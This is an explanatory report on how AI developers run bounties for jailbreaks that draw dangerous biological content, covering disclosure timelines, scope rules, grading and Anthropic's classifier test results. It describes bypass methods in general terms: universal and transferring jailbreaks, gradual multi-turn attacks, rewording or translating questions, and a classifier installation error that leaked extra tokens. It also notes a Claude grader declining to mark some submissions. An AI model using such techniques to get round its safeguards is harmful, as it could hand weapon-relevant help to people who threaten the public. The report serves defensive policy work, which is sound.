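# Disclosure rules in AI safeguard bounties: how findings about dangerous biological content are reported, held and published

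## What a safeguard bypass is, and why biology makes one hard to report

In a safeguard bounty, an AI developer offers to pay outside researchers who find ways past the protections on its models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run such bounties for biology, where the worry is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher who succeeds has a working method for getting past the protections and, often, a set of dangerous answers. Disclosure rules determine who may look for these methods, how the methods and answers are reported to the developer, who else is told, and how much the public eventually learns.

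Most of the ideas behind these rules come from software security, where researchers and companies argued over similar questions for decades before they roughly agreed on answers. Some of what they agreed on applies quite well to biology, but some of it hardly applies at all.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which distinguishes changes to the model from tools outside it. Changes to the model include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from it. The usual outside tool is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can combine these measures,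 so that a classifier may still block a request that the model's training fails to stop.

A jailbreak, or safeguard bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks are narrow, meaning the wording works for one question and fails for the next. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably draws out forbidden answers whatever the prompt. Testers can only try a finite list of questions, so universality is in practice a matter of degree. It still matters a good deal in biology, because an untrained person trying to make a weapon would have questions at every stage, many of which they could not foresee, and a narrow jailbreak would answer only one of them.

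Universal jailbreaks are not rare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that every system it had examined could still be bypassed in some way. Its red-teamers, who have permission to attack a system so that its makers can repair it, once found universal jailbreaks in minutes but now needed longer, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Many of those combinations may be similar, so the count is a poor guide to the number of separate vulnerabilities, but it does suggest that finding a jailbreak took little secret knowledge.

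Some jailbreaks also transfer, meaning they work on models from several developers. Transfer is separate from universality, which is about the range of questions a jailbreak works on, and a jailbreak can have either property without the other.

### How software security reached its settlement

A person who finds a flaw in someone else's software can tell only the company, which may do nothing, or tell everyone, which alerts attackers at the same moment as the users who need protection. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a go-between, taking in reports, working with the affected companies on fixes, and publishing advisories.

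By 2000, many in the field suspected CERT/CC of reporting flaws only to vendors. Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws* describes the dispute. "Full disclosure" outlets such as SecurityFocus, on one side, would post an exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack) even while someone was still trying to reach the vendor. SecurityFocus's technology chief, Elias Levy, argued that vendors dismissed a flaw as "merely a theoretical problem" until an exploit existed.

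CERT/CC took a middle course. In October 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced on a security mailing list that the centre would publish the flaws reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with earlier or later dates for unusual cases. It would still not distribute exploits, because CERT/CC (2000) reasoned that few people benefit from an exploit compared with the number whom malicious users harm with it. CERT/CC also argued against waiting for a fix before publishing, because researchers who see no responsible publication often feel forced to publish on their own to coerce the vendor. Allan Paller, of a security training institute, thought 45 days was far too long because attackers would not need that much time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period.

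Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised the other familiar deadline, 90 days. Project Zero (2019) recounts that its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date, and that many fixes took over six months while some never came. Under a fixed deadline, by the team's own count to July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws in time. Project Zero concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Few people who report bugs have Google behind them, so an independent researcher with the same 90-day rule might get worse results.

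This led to coordinated disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines as a process in which the public learns of a flaw only after the vendor has received a report and had sufficient time to address it. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Companies receive reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme, a standing channel that promises no payment, or through a bug bounty, which pays. Reports made through either can still be published. Google's *Expanding Transparency* states that the company will automatically publish reports to its main software bounty that arrive after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

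Disclosure periods are now getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced in November that Google's Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days it had allowed since 2021 for patches to reach users. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team will publish flaws after 90 days, whether or not they are fixed, and will shorten that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The reason is that language models make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw during an embargo, and help attackers turn a patch into an attack almost at once. For example, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to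 do so in six weeks.

AI developers disagree about how long to wait before disclosing flaws they find in other companies' software. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the period open-ended by default. The argument for shorter embargoes may well apply to jailbreaks too. If one person can assemble a universal jailbreak from publicly available parts, others probably can, so a long embargo protects less than it appears to.

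### How a biological jailbreak differs from a software bug

The first difficulty is proving the bypass safely. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide for organisations that want to accept reports, NCSC asks the finder for a benign and non-destructive demonstration. For a website flaw, she can simply make the page display a harmless message. A harmless demonstration of a biological jailbreak proves much less, because a model should answer harmless questions anyway. To show how serious the bypass is, the tester needs the model's answer to a dangerous question, and that answer is then stored in her report, the developer's inbox and her own chat history.

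An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. The risk depends on what a reader could do with the information, so a more accurate answer can be more dangerous.

It helps somewhat if the tester withholds the model's answers and sends only the prompt for the developer to run. But a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the developer may not see what the tester saw. The developer's staff also still have to produce and read hazardous text to check the claim.

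The proof also stays dangerous for longer than it does in software. Once users have installed a patch, a description of the old flaw is of little use against them. A correct answer about a pathogen stays correct even if a change to the model makes the prompt useless. The prompt needs care too, because a universal jailbreak may leave an attacker almost nothing to do except copy the text. Project Zero, by contrast, defends its release of demonstration code by saying that the code usually covers one step in a longer attack, so an attacker still has substantial work to do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more openness than developers now allow, accept that nobody can safely post a powerful universal jailbreak before the developer has blocked it.

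When a jailbreak transfers between models, it is harder to say who should receive the report. Software has a similar problem because many products share components, and organizations handle it differently. CERT/CC passes a report in advance to trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including vendors whose products are safe. Project Zero does not share reports with third parties by default, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when vendors did so. It is possible to work out which products contain a shared component, but the only way to learn which models a jailbreak works on is to try it, and every trial may produce more hazardous text and break another company's terms of use. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", although strictly the coordination problem comes from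 transfer, not universality. For some models, there may be nobody who can act on the warning, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

It is also hard to say when a jailbreak has been fixed. Many software bugs have a clear remedy in the code, but a fault in a model may require retraining or a change of design, as Cattell and colleagues explain. Because models behave probabilistically, there is no sharp line between a working flaw and a fixed one. A prompt that succeeded every time may still succeed one time in twenty after the repair. Outsiders often cannot tell which version of a model they are using, so a researcher whose prompt stops working may not know whether the developer fixed anything. A broad repair also has a drawback for the developer, because a classifier that blocks more will turn away more legitimate biologists.

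Developers and researchers disagree about how hard such repairs are. Google has said that problems of this sort need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They could both be right about different jailbreaks. Software fixes can also fail. In 2022 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys bugs and passes them to vendors, complained of "placebo" patches that left flaws open, and it set shorter deadlines for flaws that survived a failed patch, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). Project Zero's new policy goes further. Because the team argued with vendors so often over whether bugs were fixed, it no longer lets that question affect the publication date. This policy suits biology badly, because a bypass might still work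 when the publication date arrives.

The remaining difference is severity, which most security teams lack the expertise to judge in biology. An engineer can run an exploit and rate the flaw on a common scale, but nobody can responsibly check a biological answer by carrying it out. The answer may be fluent, detailed and wrong, or it may be right but available in any university library. Its severity depends on uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other available sources, and judging that takes someone who knows the biology and the published literature. The person who found the jailbreak is often no better placed than the engineer, as she may be skilled at prompting but know too little biology to tell how dangerous the answer is. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC and AISI broadly welcomed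 disclosure programmes for safeguards in September 2025, but listed how to grade severity and how to handle attacks that transfer among the questions that still needed research.

### One imaginary report

CERT/CC's *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a loop in which the finder repeatedly asks what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" until there is no one left to tell. A hypothetical case shows how often a biological finding raises those questions, and where someone needs to have written an answer in advance.

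A security researcher with no training in biology has a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards on several unrelated topics. She suspects it would also work on biology, but trying it would break the developer's usage policy, and the company might close her account or sue her. She needs a rule on who may test and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban someone who tests in good faith within stated limits. She also needs to know which questions to ask, because if she writes her own, she may draw out more dangerous material than she needs to prove that the bypass works.

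Suppose she has permission, and the model answers eight dangerous questions in detail. The answers are now in her account history, in screenshots, and perhaps in an automatic backup she has forgotten about. With a rule on evidence, she would know when to stop and what to save, and with a rule on storage, she would know where to keep it.

Two days later she writes to the developer. She needs a secure channel, because an ordinary support form could expose the text to staff who have no reason to see it. She also needs instructions on what to include and how long to wait for a reply. If she had found a software bug and the vendor didn't respond, she could turn to CERT/CC. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that CERT/CC would check the report, try to reach the vendor and begin planning publication 45 days after its first attempt. A coordinator that took her report of the bypass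 would need people cleared to read it and secure storage.

The developer replies and reproduces the result. Its biologist finds five answers correct, two wrong, and one that is in any textbook. Whether this counts as a serious bypass, and how much the bounty pays, depends on the grading standard and who applies it. If the researcher disagrees with the decision, she needs a way to contest it.

By day 30 the developer has retrained a classifier. Her original prompt now fails, but a variant still works occasionally. Someone has to decide whether that counts as a fix, and whether she may keep testing to find out. She also wonders whether other companies' models have the same weakness. A rule on sharing would determine whether she may warn those companies or must leave that to the developer, and whether she or the developer should inform a government. If she has signed a non-disclosure agreement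 (NDA), a contract that forbids her to reveal stated information, she may need permission before she warns anyone. The NCSC's toolkit advises organisations not to force NDAs on people who report software flaws.

A software embargo normally has an end date, such as day 45 or day 90. Here the parties must agree whether to count from the report or from the repair, whether the embargo ends at all, and how much to publish. Project Zero offers a partial precedent. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team began naming the vendor, the product and the date of a report within about a week, while withholding all technical details until the deadline. Our researcher could similarly say that a bypass existed and when she reported it. The general method, the exact prompt and the eight answers each need a separate decision, and the case for ever publishing the answers is weak. She also needs to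 be told whether to delete the copies she still has, by when, and how the developer will confirm that she has done so.

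## Who may test, and which findings programmes accept

Researchers must apply for permission to ask a model dangerous biological questions. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept applications year-round, and both require a non-disclosure agreement. Each company accepts only a narrow class of finding, so a tester admitted to a programme can get hazardous text from a model and still not have a finding that qualifies.

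### How a tester gets in

The application is short. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which announced the company's first biological round, asked for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI (2026) asked only for a name, an affiliation and experience. Anthropic has its own form and reviews applications as they arrive.

Neither company has said much about how it chooses among applicants. In 2025, OpenAI asked for experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and it also invited a list of trusted biological red-teamers. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, was addressed to experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks in language models. A security researcher who knows no biology could therefore qualify for either programme, while a biologist who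 has never attacked a model would probably have a better chance at OpenAI.

The track record requirement is awkward because probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. Outsiders therefore have few permitted ways to build a record in biological jailbreaks. Presumably most applicants offer work on other subjects, or work they did for another developer.

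Anthropic (2025) said its programme was invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. The year before, it had said that it planned to open the programme more broadly, but applicants still need its approval. A small group also means that fewer people hold the question set, which seems at least as good a reason, though Anthropic did not give it. The question set is the confidential list of harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer to win.

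Applicants must then sign an NDA. In its 2025 rounds, OpenAI also required one from their collaborators, so a tester could not informally ask a biologist friend for help. Some people drop out at this point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's 2026 round but thought the NDA "a lot to ask".

OpenAI's testers must already have a ChatGPT account, and the company brings them onto a separate bounty platform. Anthropic instead works through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties for others. The tester receives an invitation there and opens a developer account with Anthropic, using an email address issued by HackerOne. She then gets free use of a model alias, a name that always points to the model and classifiers running on Anthropic's most advanced system. She may use the alias only for authorised red-teaming. This arrangement presumably lets Anthropic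 tell her dangerous questions apart from those of an ordinary customer, which helps both sides.

Admission takes time, and an applicant may already have a working jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) admitted testers in cohorts and told applicants who missed the first that they might get into a later one without reapplying. While an applicant waits, the developer does not know about her jailbreak unless she reports it another way.

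### From short contests to standing programmes

Anthropic began first. It already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, and in August 2024 it offered outsiders early access to a safeguard system it had not yet deployed. In May 2025 it did the same with an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written list of principles about what content to allow. That round ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4, which by March 2026 it described as ongoing. Testing had therefore moved from undeployed safeguards to a deployed model. A developer can repair a flaw in an unreleased safeguard before any attacker encounters it, but anyone else who finds a jailbreak of a deployed model can use it.

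From the start, OpenAI's bounty has tested models already in use, at first in short rounds. The July 2025 round was open to applications for twelve days. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) closed applications on 15 September, with testing to begin the next day. OpenAI apparently took no more applications until 23 April 2026, so for seven months a researcher who found a biological jailbreak in ChatGPT had no round to apply to. In July 2026 the company made the bounty a standing private programme and told past applicants that they did not need to reapply.

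| Opened | Developer | What testers attack | Subject of the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | A safeguard system not yet released | CBRN weapons and cyber security |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN weapons |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Not stated in the announcement |
| Standing (terms of March 2026) | Anthropic | Classifiers on its latest, most advanced model | Biology |
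| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions, biology and chemistry |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Ten questions, biology and chemistry |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five questions, biology |
| Standing (July 2026) | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, with GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A set biosafety challenge |

Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are in scope today. Anthropic's terms don't list specific models, because the alias switches to a more advanced model whenever the company deploys one. In late October 2026, OpenAI's public page still listed GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope after 27 July. OpenAI has a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it says went through internal and external jailbreak testing. Astra may well be in scope too, since OpenAI described the programme as covering its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward and promised to tell participants about changes.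 But someone who has found a biological jailbreak in Astra cannot tell from the page whether it is worth applying.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August 2026 about bounties that open for a month or two and target one product. OpenAI had by then dealt with the complaint about short opening periods. The complaint about targeting one product still has some force, since the public scope remains a single model.

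### What the scope rules leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both want universal jailbreaks. OpenAI set the strictest rule, requiring a single prompt to get every question answered. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, a jailbreak was universal if it got answers to "a defined number" of specific harmful questions, which need not mean all of them. OpenAI may still pay something for a partial success, and in 2025 it offered a smaller prize to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. It did not list that prize for the GPT-5.5 round, so several narrow jailbreaks that together covered every question became a partial success at best.

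The number of questions matters because models do not answer consistently. If a prompt gets an answer nine times in ten, and each question is an independent trial, the prompt would get answers to all ten questions in one pass about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and to all five about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Real questions are not independent, since a prompt that works on one is more likely to work on a similar one. OpenAI may also have made the five questions harder than the ten. So the change from ten to five did not necessarily make the challenge easier.

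A narrow jailbreak does not qualify for the main prize, however dangerous its one answer is. This makes sense if the main concern is novices, who would need help at every stage, but less sense for a trained biologist stuck at one step, who may need only one answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard narrow jailbreaks in high-risk fields as dangerous too, citing an alleged narrow jailbreak in cyber security that led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

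The subject of the bounties has also become narrower. Anthropic's bounty covered CBRN weapons and cyber security, then CBRN weapons alone, then biology, and OpenAI dropped chemistry between its second and third rounds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' programmes as bounties for CBRN content, but a jailbreak that works only on chemical weapons does not fit either company's current challenge. Perhaps few jailbreaks work only on chemistry, since a method that defeats safeguards there will often defeat them on biology as well. The tester could then submit it, provided she has permission to test it on biology.

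A dangerous answer about biology counts only if it responds to one of the set questions. Anthropic shares its list with accepted participants and wants answers that are highly specific as well as harmful. Restricting the questions limits how much hazardous text testers elicit and gives them all the same target.

OpenAI's rules for its first three rounds required the prompt to work from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages. This shows that the prompt alone produced the answer, and it lets OpenAI's staff repeat the test by pasting in the same text. The rule excludes gradual attacks, in which a user sends many harmless-looking messages to lead the model towards an answer it would have refused at the start, though a real attacker has no reason to avoid that method. OpenAI evidently tests for something like it elsewhere, as it reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks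 better than GPT-5.6 Sol "across longer trajectories".

In September 2025 OpenAI added a rule that the prompt must succeed "without prompting moderation". The company did not define this in its announcement, but it most likely means that an answer does not count if OpenAI's monitoring flags or blocks the exchange. Whether the rule excludes important findings depends on when the monitoring acts. If it stops the text before the user sees it, the safeguard has worked and there is little to report. If it flags the conversation afterwards, OpenAI can close the account, but the user has already read the answer. Anthropic has no such rule in its public terms and lists testing its monitoring among the programme's aims, though a winning jailbreak must still get past the classifiers.

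A programme can also exclude a finding because of the product in which it was made. In April 2026 OpenAI accepted jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, its desktop application for programming. A prompt that drew the same answers from the model in ChatGPT was out of scope. OpenAI has some reason to concentrate testers on one product, since safeguards can differ between products, but a researcher's report could be rejected over a difference that would not matter to an attacker.

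### How other AI companies treat jailbreaks

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that most AI companies do not invite reports of jailbreaks. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and on the company's own site. They coded what the policies accept and exclude, and used archived copies to trace changes from 2018 to August 2025. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

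The study found no disclosure channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36 per cent), while 48 (18 per cent) explicitly mentioned AI risks in their policies. Only 11 policy entries dealt with jailbreaking, of which 3 (27 per cent) put it in scope and 8 excluded it. This sample is too small to give a good estimate of how the industry as a whole treats jailbreaks, since one more acceptance would have raised the figure to 36 per cent. Policies more often accepted flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All 9 entries on unauthorised access to data were in scope, as were 9 of the 10 on copying a model.

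A company whose policy does not mention jailbreaks might still accept one. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which makes AI programming tools and has fixed AI flaws that its policy does not mention. They also found 10 companies with private programmes whose scope they could not see. Biological bounties are often private, so a survey of public policies will tend to miss them. The study's data stop in August 2025, so it also misses everything that OpenAI launched in 2026. Its main finding about the companies that make the models is probably still sound. Only 8 per cent of these companies had no disclosure channel, against 68 per cent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, so a model provider that does not accept jailbreaks has usually chosen not to.

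Google has explained in the most detail why it excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company's AI reward programme of October 2025 covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak private data or steal parts of a model, but not jailbreaks. Google said it did not believe a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants jailbreaks reported through the feedback buttons in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method.

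Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policies: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first reason comes from ordinary security, where a flaw matters because it lets one person harm another through the product. It does not fit biology, because someone who obtains instructions for a pathogen could endanger people who have never used the product, without affecting any other user's session.

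The argument that a bounty is infeasible is stronger, and OpenAI has made it too. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that model safety problems do not suit bug bounties because they are not separate flaws "that can be fixed directly". Yet OpenAI runs a biological bounty. The two positions are compatible if the problem is with open programmes, which could attract thousands of reports of minor faults such as rudeness. A bounty with selected testers and a fixed list of questions avoids most of those reports. Google's reasons therefore explain why it does not pay for every jailbreak, but not why it has no restricted bounty for the most dangerous ones.

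When OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March, it put jailbreaks out of scope and referred researchers to the private campaigns it occasionally runs on subjects such as biology. The public bounty accepts other AI flaws, such as text an attacker plants to hijack another user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. It specifically rules out jailbreaks that return information anyone could easily find with a search engine.

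Google (2023) similarly excluded harmful answers that were already online. Both exclusions are crude tests of uplift. They work well enough for a single well-known fact, but less well when the model has found and assembled public facts that a novice would not have known to look for.

Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also exclude jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Piao and colleagues quote Meta's objection that some AI problems "cannot consistently be reproduced". The objection is fair, but a programme can set a reproducibility threshold, as OpenAI does with its 50 per cent rule for hijacked agents. xAI's bounty terms direct researchers who find problems with a model to a safety email address.

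Amazon appears to have divided its reports much as OpenAI has. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, it treated some problems with model output as questions of "responsible AI usage" with no clear effect on security. But CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* describes a later, invitation-only bounty for Amazon's Nova models. It covers jailbreaks, and researchers would also test whether the models could help someone make CBRN weapons. Amazon planned to choose the participants the following year. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not count this programme when they name OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, so their claim may be slightly too strong.

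Piao and colleagues class Microsoft among the most active supporters of reports of AI flaws. It changed its AI rules more often than any other company they studied, and it publishes a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. However, they report no Microsoft bounty for biological jailbreaks.

### When a developer is ready to run a programme

Not every developer should rush to open a bounty or disclosure programme. In September 2025, the NCSC and AISI published joint advice on using these programmes for safeguard bypasses. The advice drew on AISI's work testing safeguards and judging a public red-teaming contest, and on the NCSC's own research. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents it as an attempt to see how far methods from cyber security can help with AI.

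The two bodies' first condition is that a developer already has mature processes for managing security and ordinary disclosures. Otherwise, as Rowe summarises in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, it may mishandle the bypasses that people report. The risk is greater in biology, because a developer without secure channels and trained staff would be inviting strangers to send it hazardous text that it could not protect. According to Infosecurity Magazine, sorting and managing the reports may also be expensive, even before the developer repairs anything.

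NCSC and AISI also advise developers to review their safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses they find before launching a programme. Developers then avoid paying outsiders to rediscover known problems, and fewer people need to handle dangerous answers. Participants should have a clearly defined scope, so that they know what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique identifier for each one and tools for copying and sharing it.

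OpenAI's clean-chat rule and fixed questions fit this advice well because they make clear what a tester has to achieve and make her result easier to repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic do less well at telling people outside their programmes which models are in scope, though NCSC and AISI left open how public such programmes should be. NCSC and AISI also warned that running a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

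The advice implies that a biological bounty would be premature for the 96 companies where Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel. They suggest that such companies at least publish an email address for reports and, ideally, promise not to pursue researchers who use it. Google, by contrast, has paid outsiders for reports of AI flaws since 2023, so inexperience is probably not why it has no biological bounty.

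## How a reported bypass is graded and paid for

The company whose safeguards are being tested writes the questions, grades the answers and sets the payment for a jailbreak. Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it does this, mostly in research papers. OpenAI has published much less, so most of what outsiders know about grading comes from Anthropic.

### What the questions measure

Nobody can safely test whether a jailbreak would help someone make a weapon, so a developer counts how many of its confidential questions the model answers when jailbroken. Anthropic forbids participants from revealing its list of questions. A public list could itself be hazardous, since it would show attackers which steps the developer considers important or difficult.

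Bounty questions can be safe to read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the ten CBRN questions used in Anthropic's first bounty as "non-infohazardous", meaning that they give away nothing harmful. Anthropic later put eight questions about chemical weapons on a public web page. But the paper also recommends asking what a malicious person would really need to know, and a question reveals more the closer it comes to a real obstacle. A developer that keeps its list secret can therefore ask better questions.

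The choice of questions also affects how strong a safeguard looks. In the first bounty, only four reports got an acceptable answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. If all ten questions had been as hard as the hardest, the same classifier would have looked much stronger. Outsiders cannot judge this effect because they cannot see the list. Testers can see the list and adapt a jailbreak to it, so one that gets answers to all eight questions might fail on a ninth.

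### How the answers are scored

Language models did most of the grading in the first bounty. Sharma and colleagues first put each question to a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. A language model turned those answers into a rubric listing the points a full answer should contain, and another counted how many of those points each tester's output covered. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the helpful-only model's average score. In one published example, an answer in French earned 6 out of 12 points, so the grader could score text that a tester had disguised by translation.

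This procedure measures how close an answer comes to the unguarded model's answer, so the rubric may reward a tester for repeating that model's mistakes and take points off a correct answer that uses another method. Anthropic's current terms base payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are, so the company may now check the facts in some other way. Automated grading of biology is still fairly unproven. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, describes a trial on instructions for common laboratory procedures and concludes that the grader needed a more rigorous accuracy study.

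The grading was easier to beat than the classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, in most of the best-scoring reports the tester had either reworded the question until it looked innocent or obtained an answer long enough to cover many rubric points. The researchers believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The grader could also score answers too low, because it had trouble telling general knowledge from instructions that someone could act on.

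Anthropic used Claude as the grader for its 2025 public demonstration, and Claude declined to mark about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on one question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that running the grader again would have changed 0.26 per cent of the results. This estimate covers only the refusals, and the page gives no comparable figure for answers that Claude marked wrongly.

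### What a jailbreak earns

Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in its first bounty, $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in its March 2026 terms. OpenAI raised its maximum from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 and applied the increase to the GPT-5.5 testing already under way.

Most successful testers will earn less than the maximum. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale and decides what counts by its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI also decides at its own discretion what to pay for a partial success. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks. Because participants may not discuss their findings, a tester who is told that their report duplicates an earlier one has to trust that the company is right.

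*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during its later research, Anthropic raised the payment for jailbreaks that answered every question, cut it for those that answered fewer, and added a 5 per cent bonus for each answer that reached 75 per cent of an unguarded model's score. These changes encourage testers to look for universal jailbreaks, but they also give a tester whose jailbreak works on five questions a reason to withhold it while working on the other three. The developer cannot fix the flaw until the tester reports it.

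The rewards look smaller relative to the time testers spend. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the first bounty for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour on average, though the money was presumably shared very unevenly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market. A universal biological jailbreak might well be worth more than $50,000 to the wrong buyer, so the bounties probably depend a good deal on most testers not wanting to sell that way.

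### What the Constitutional Classifiers bounties found

In the first bounty, testers attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, and about 183 of them actively took part over two months. Each could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

None of the 113 reports got acceptable answers to all ten questions, though nine got them for more than six. Sharma and colleagues then raised the pass mark from half the detail in an unguarded model's answers to all of it. At that level, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and the best tester had passing answers to six across all her reports.

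One reported jailbreak at first appeared to get answers to every question. The team traced it to an error in how Anthropic had installed the classifier, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it makes sense if the purpose is to test the classifier, but an attacker who found the same error would still have received the answers.

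The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, so the result is only weak evidence about a classifier that customers would tolerate.

Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer himself and change the prompt considerably for some other questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to get through all the questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with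 a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 in total, including prizes for two people who had won neither.

Willison (2025), who writes a blog on software, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, since one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's later research partly answers this. Cunningham and colleagues also count "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that pass more than five of eight questions at the half-detail mark. They compared four systems:

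| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that refers suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None at a detail similar to an unguarded model's |
| The production system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

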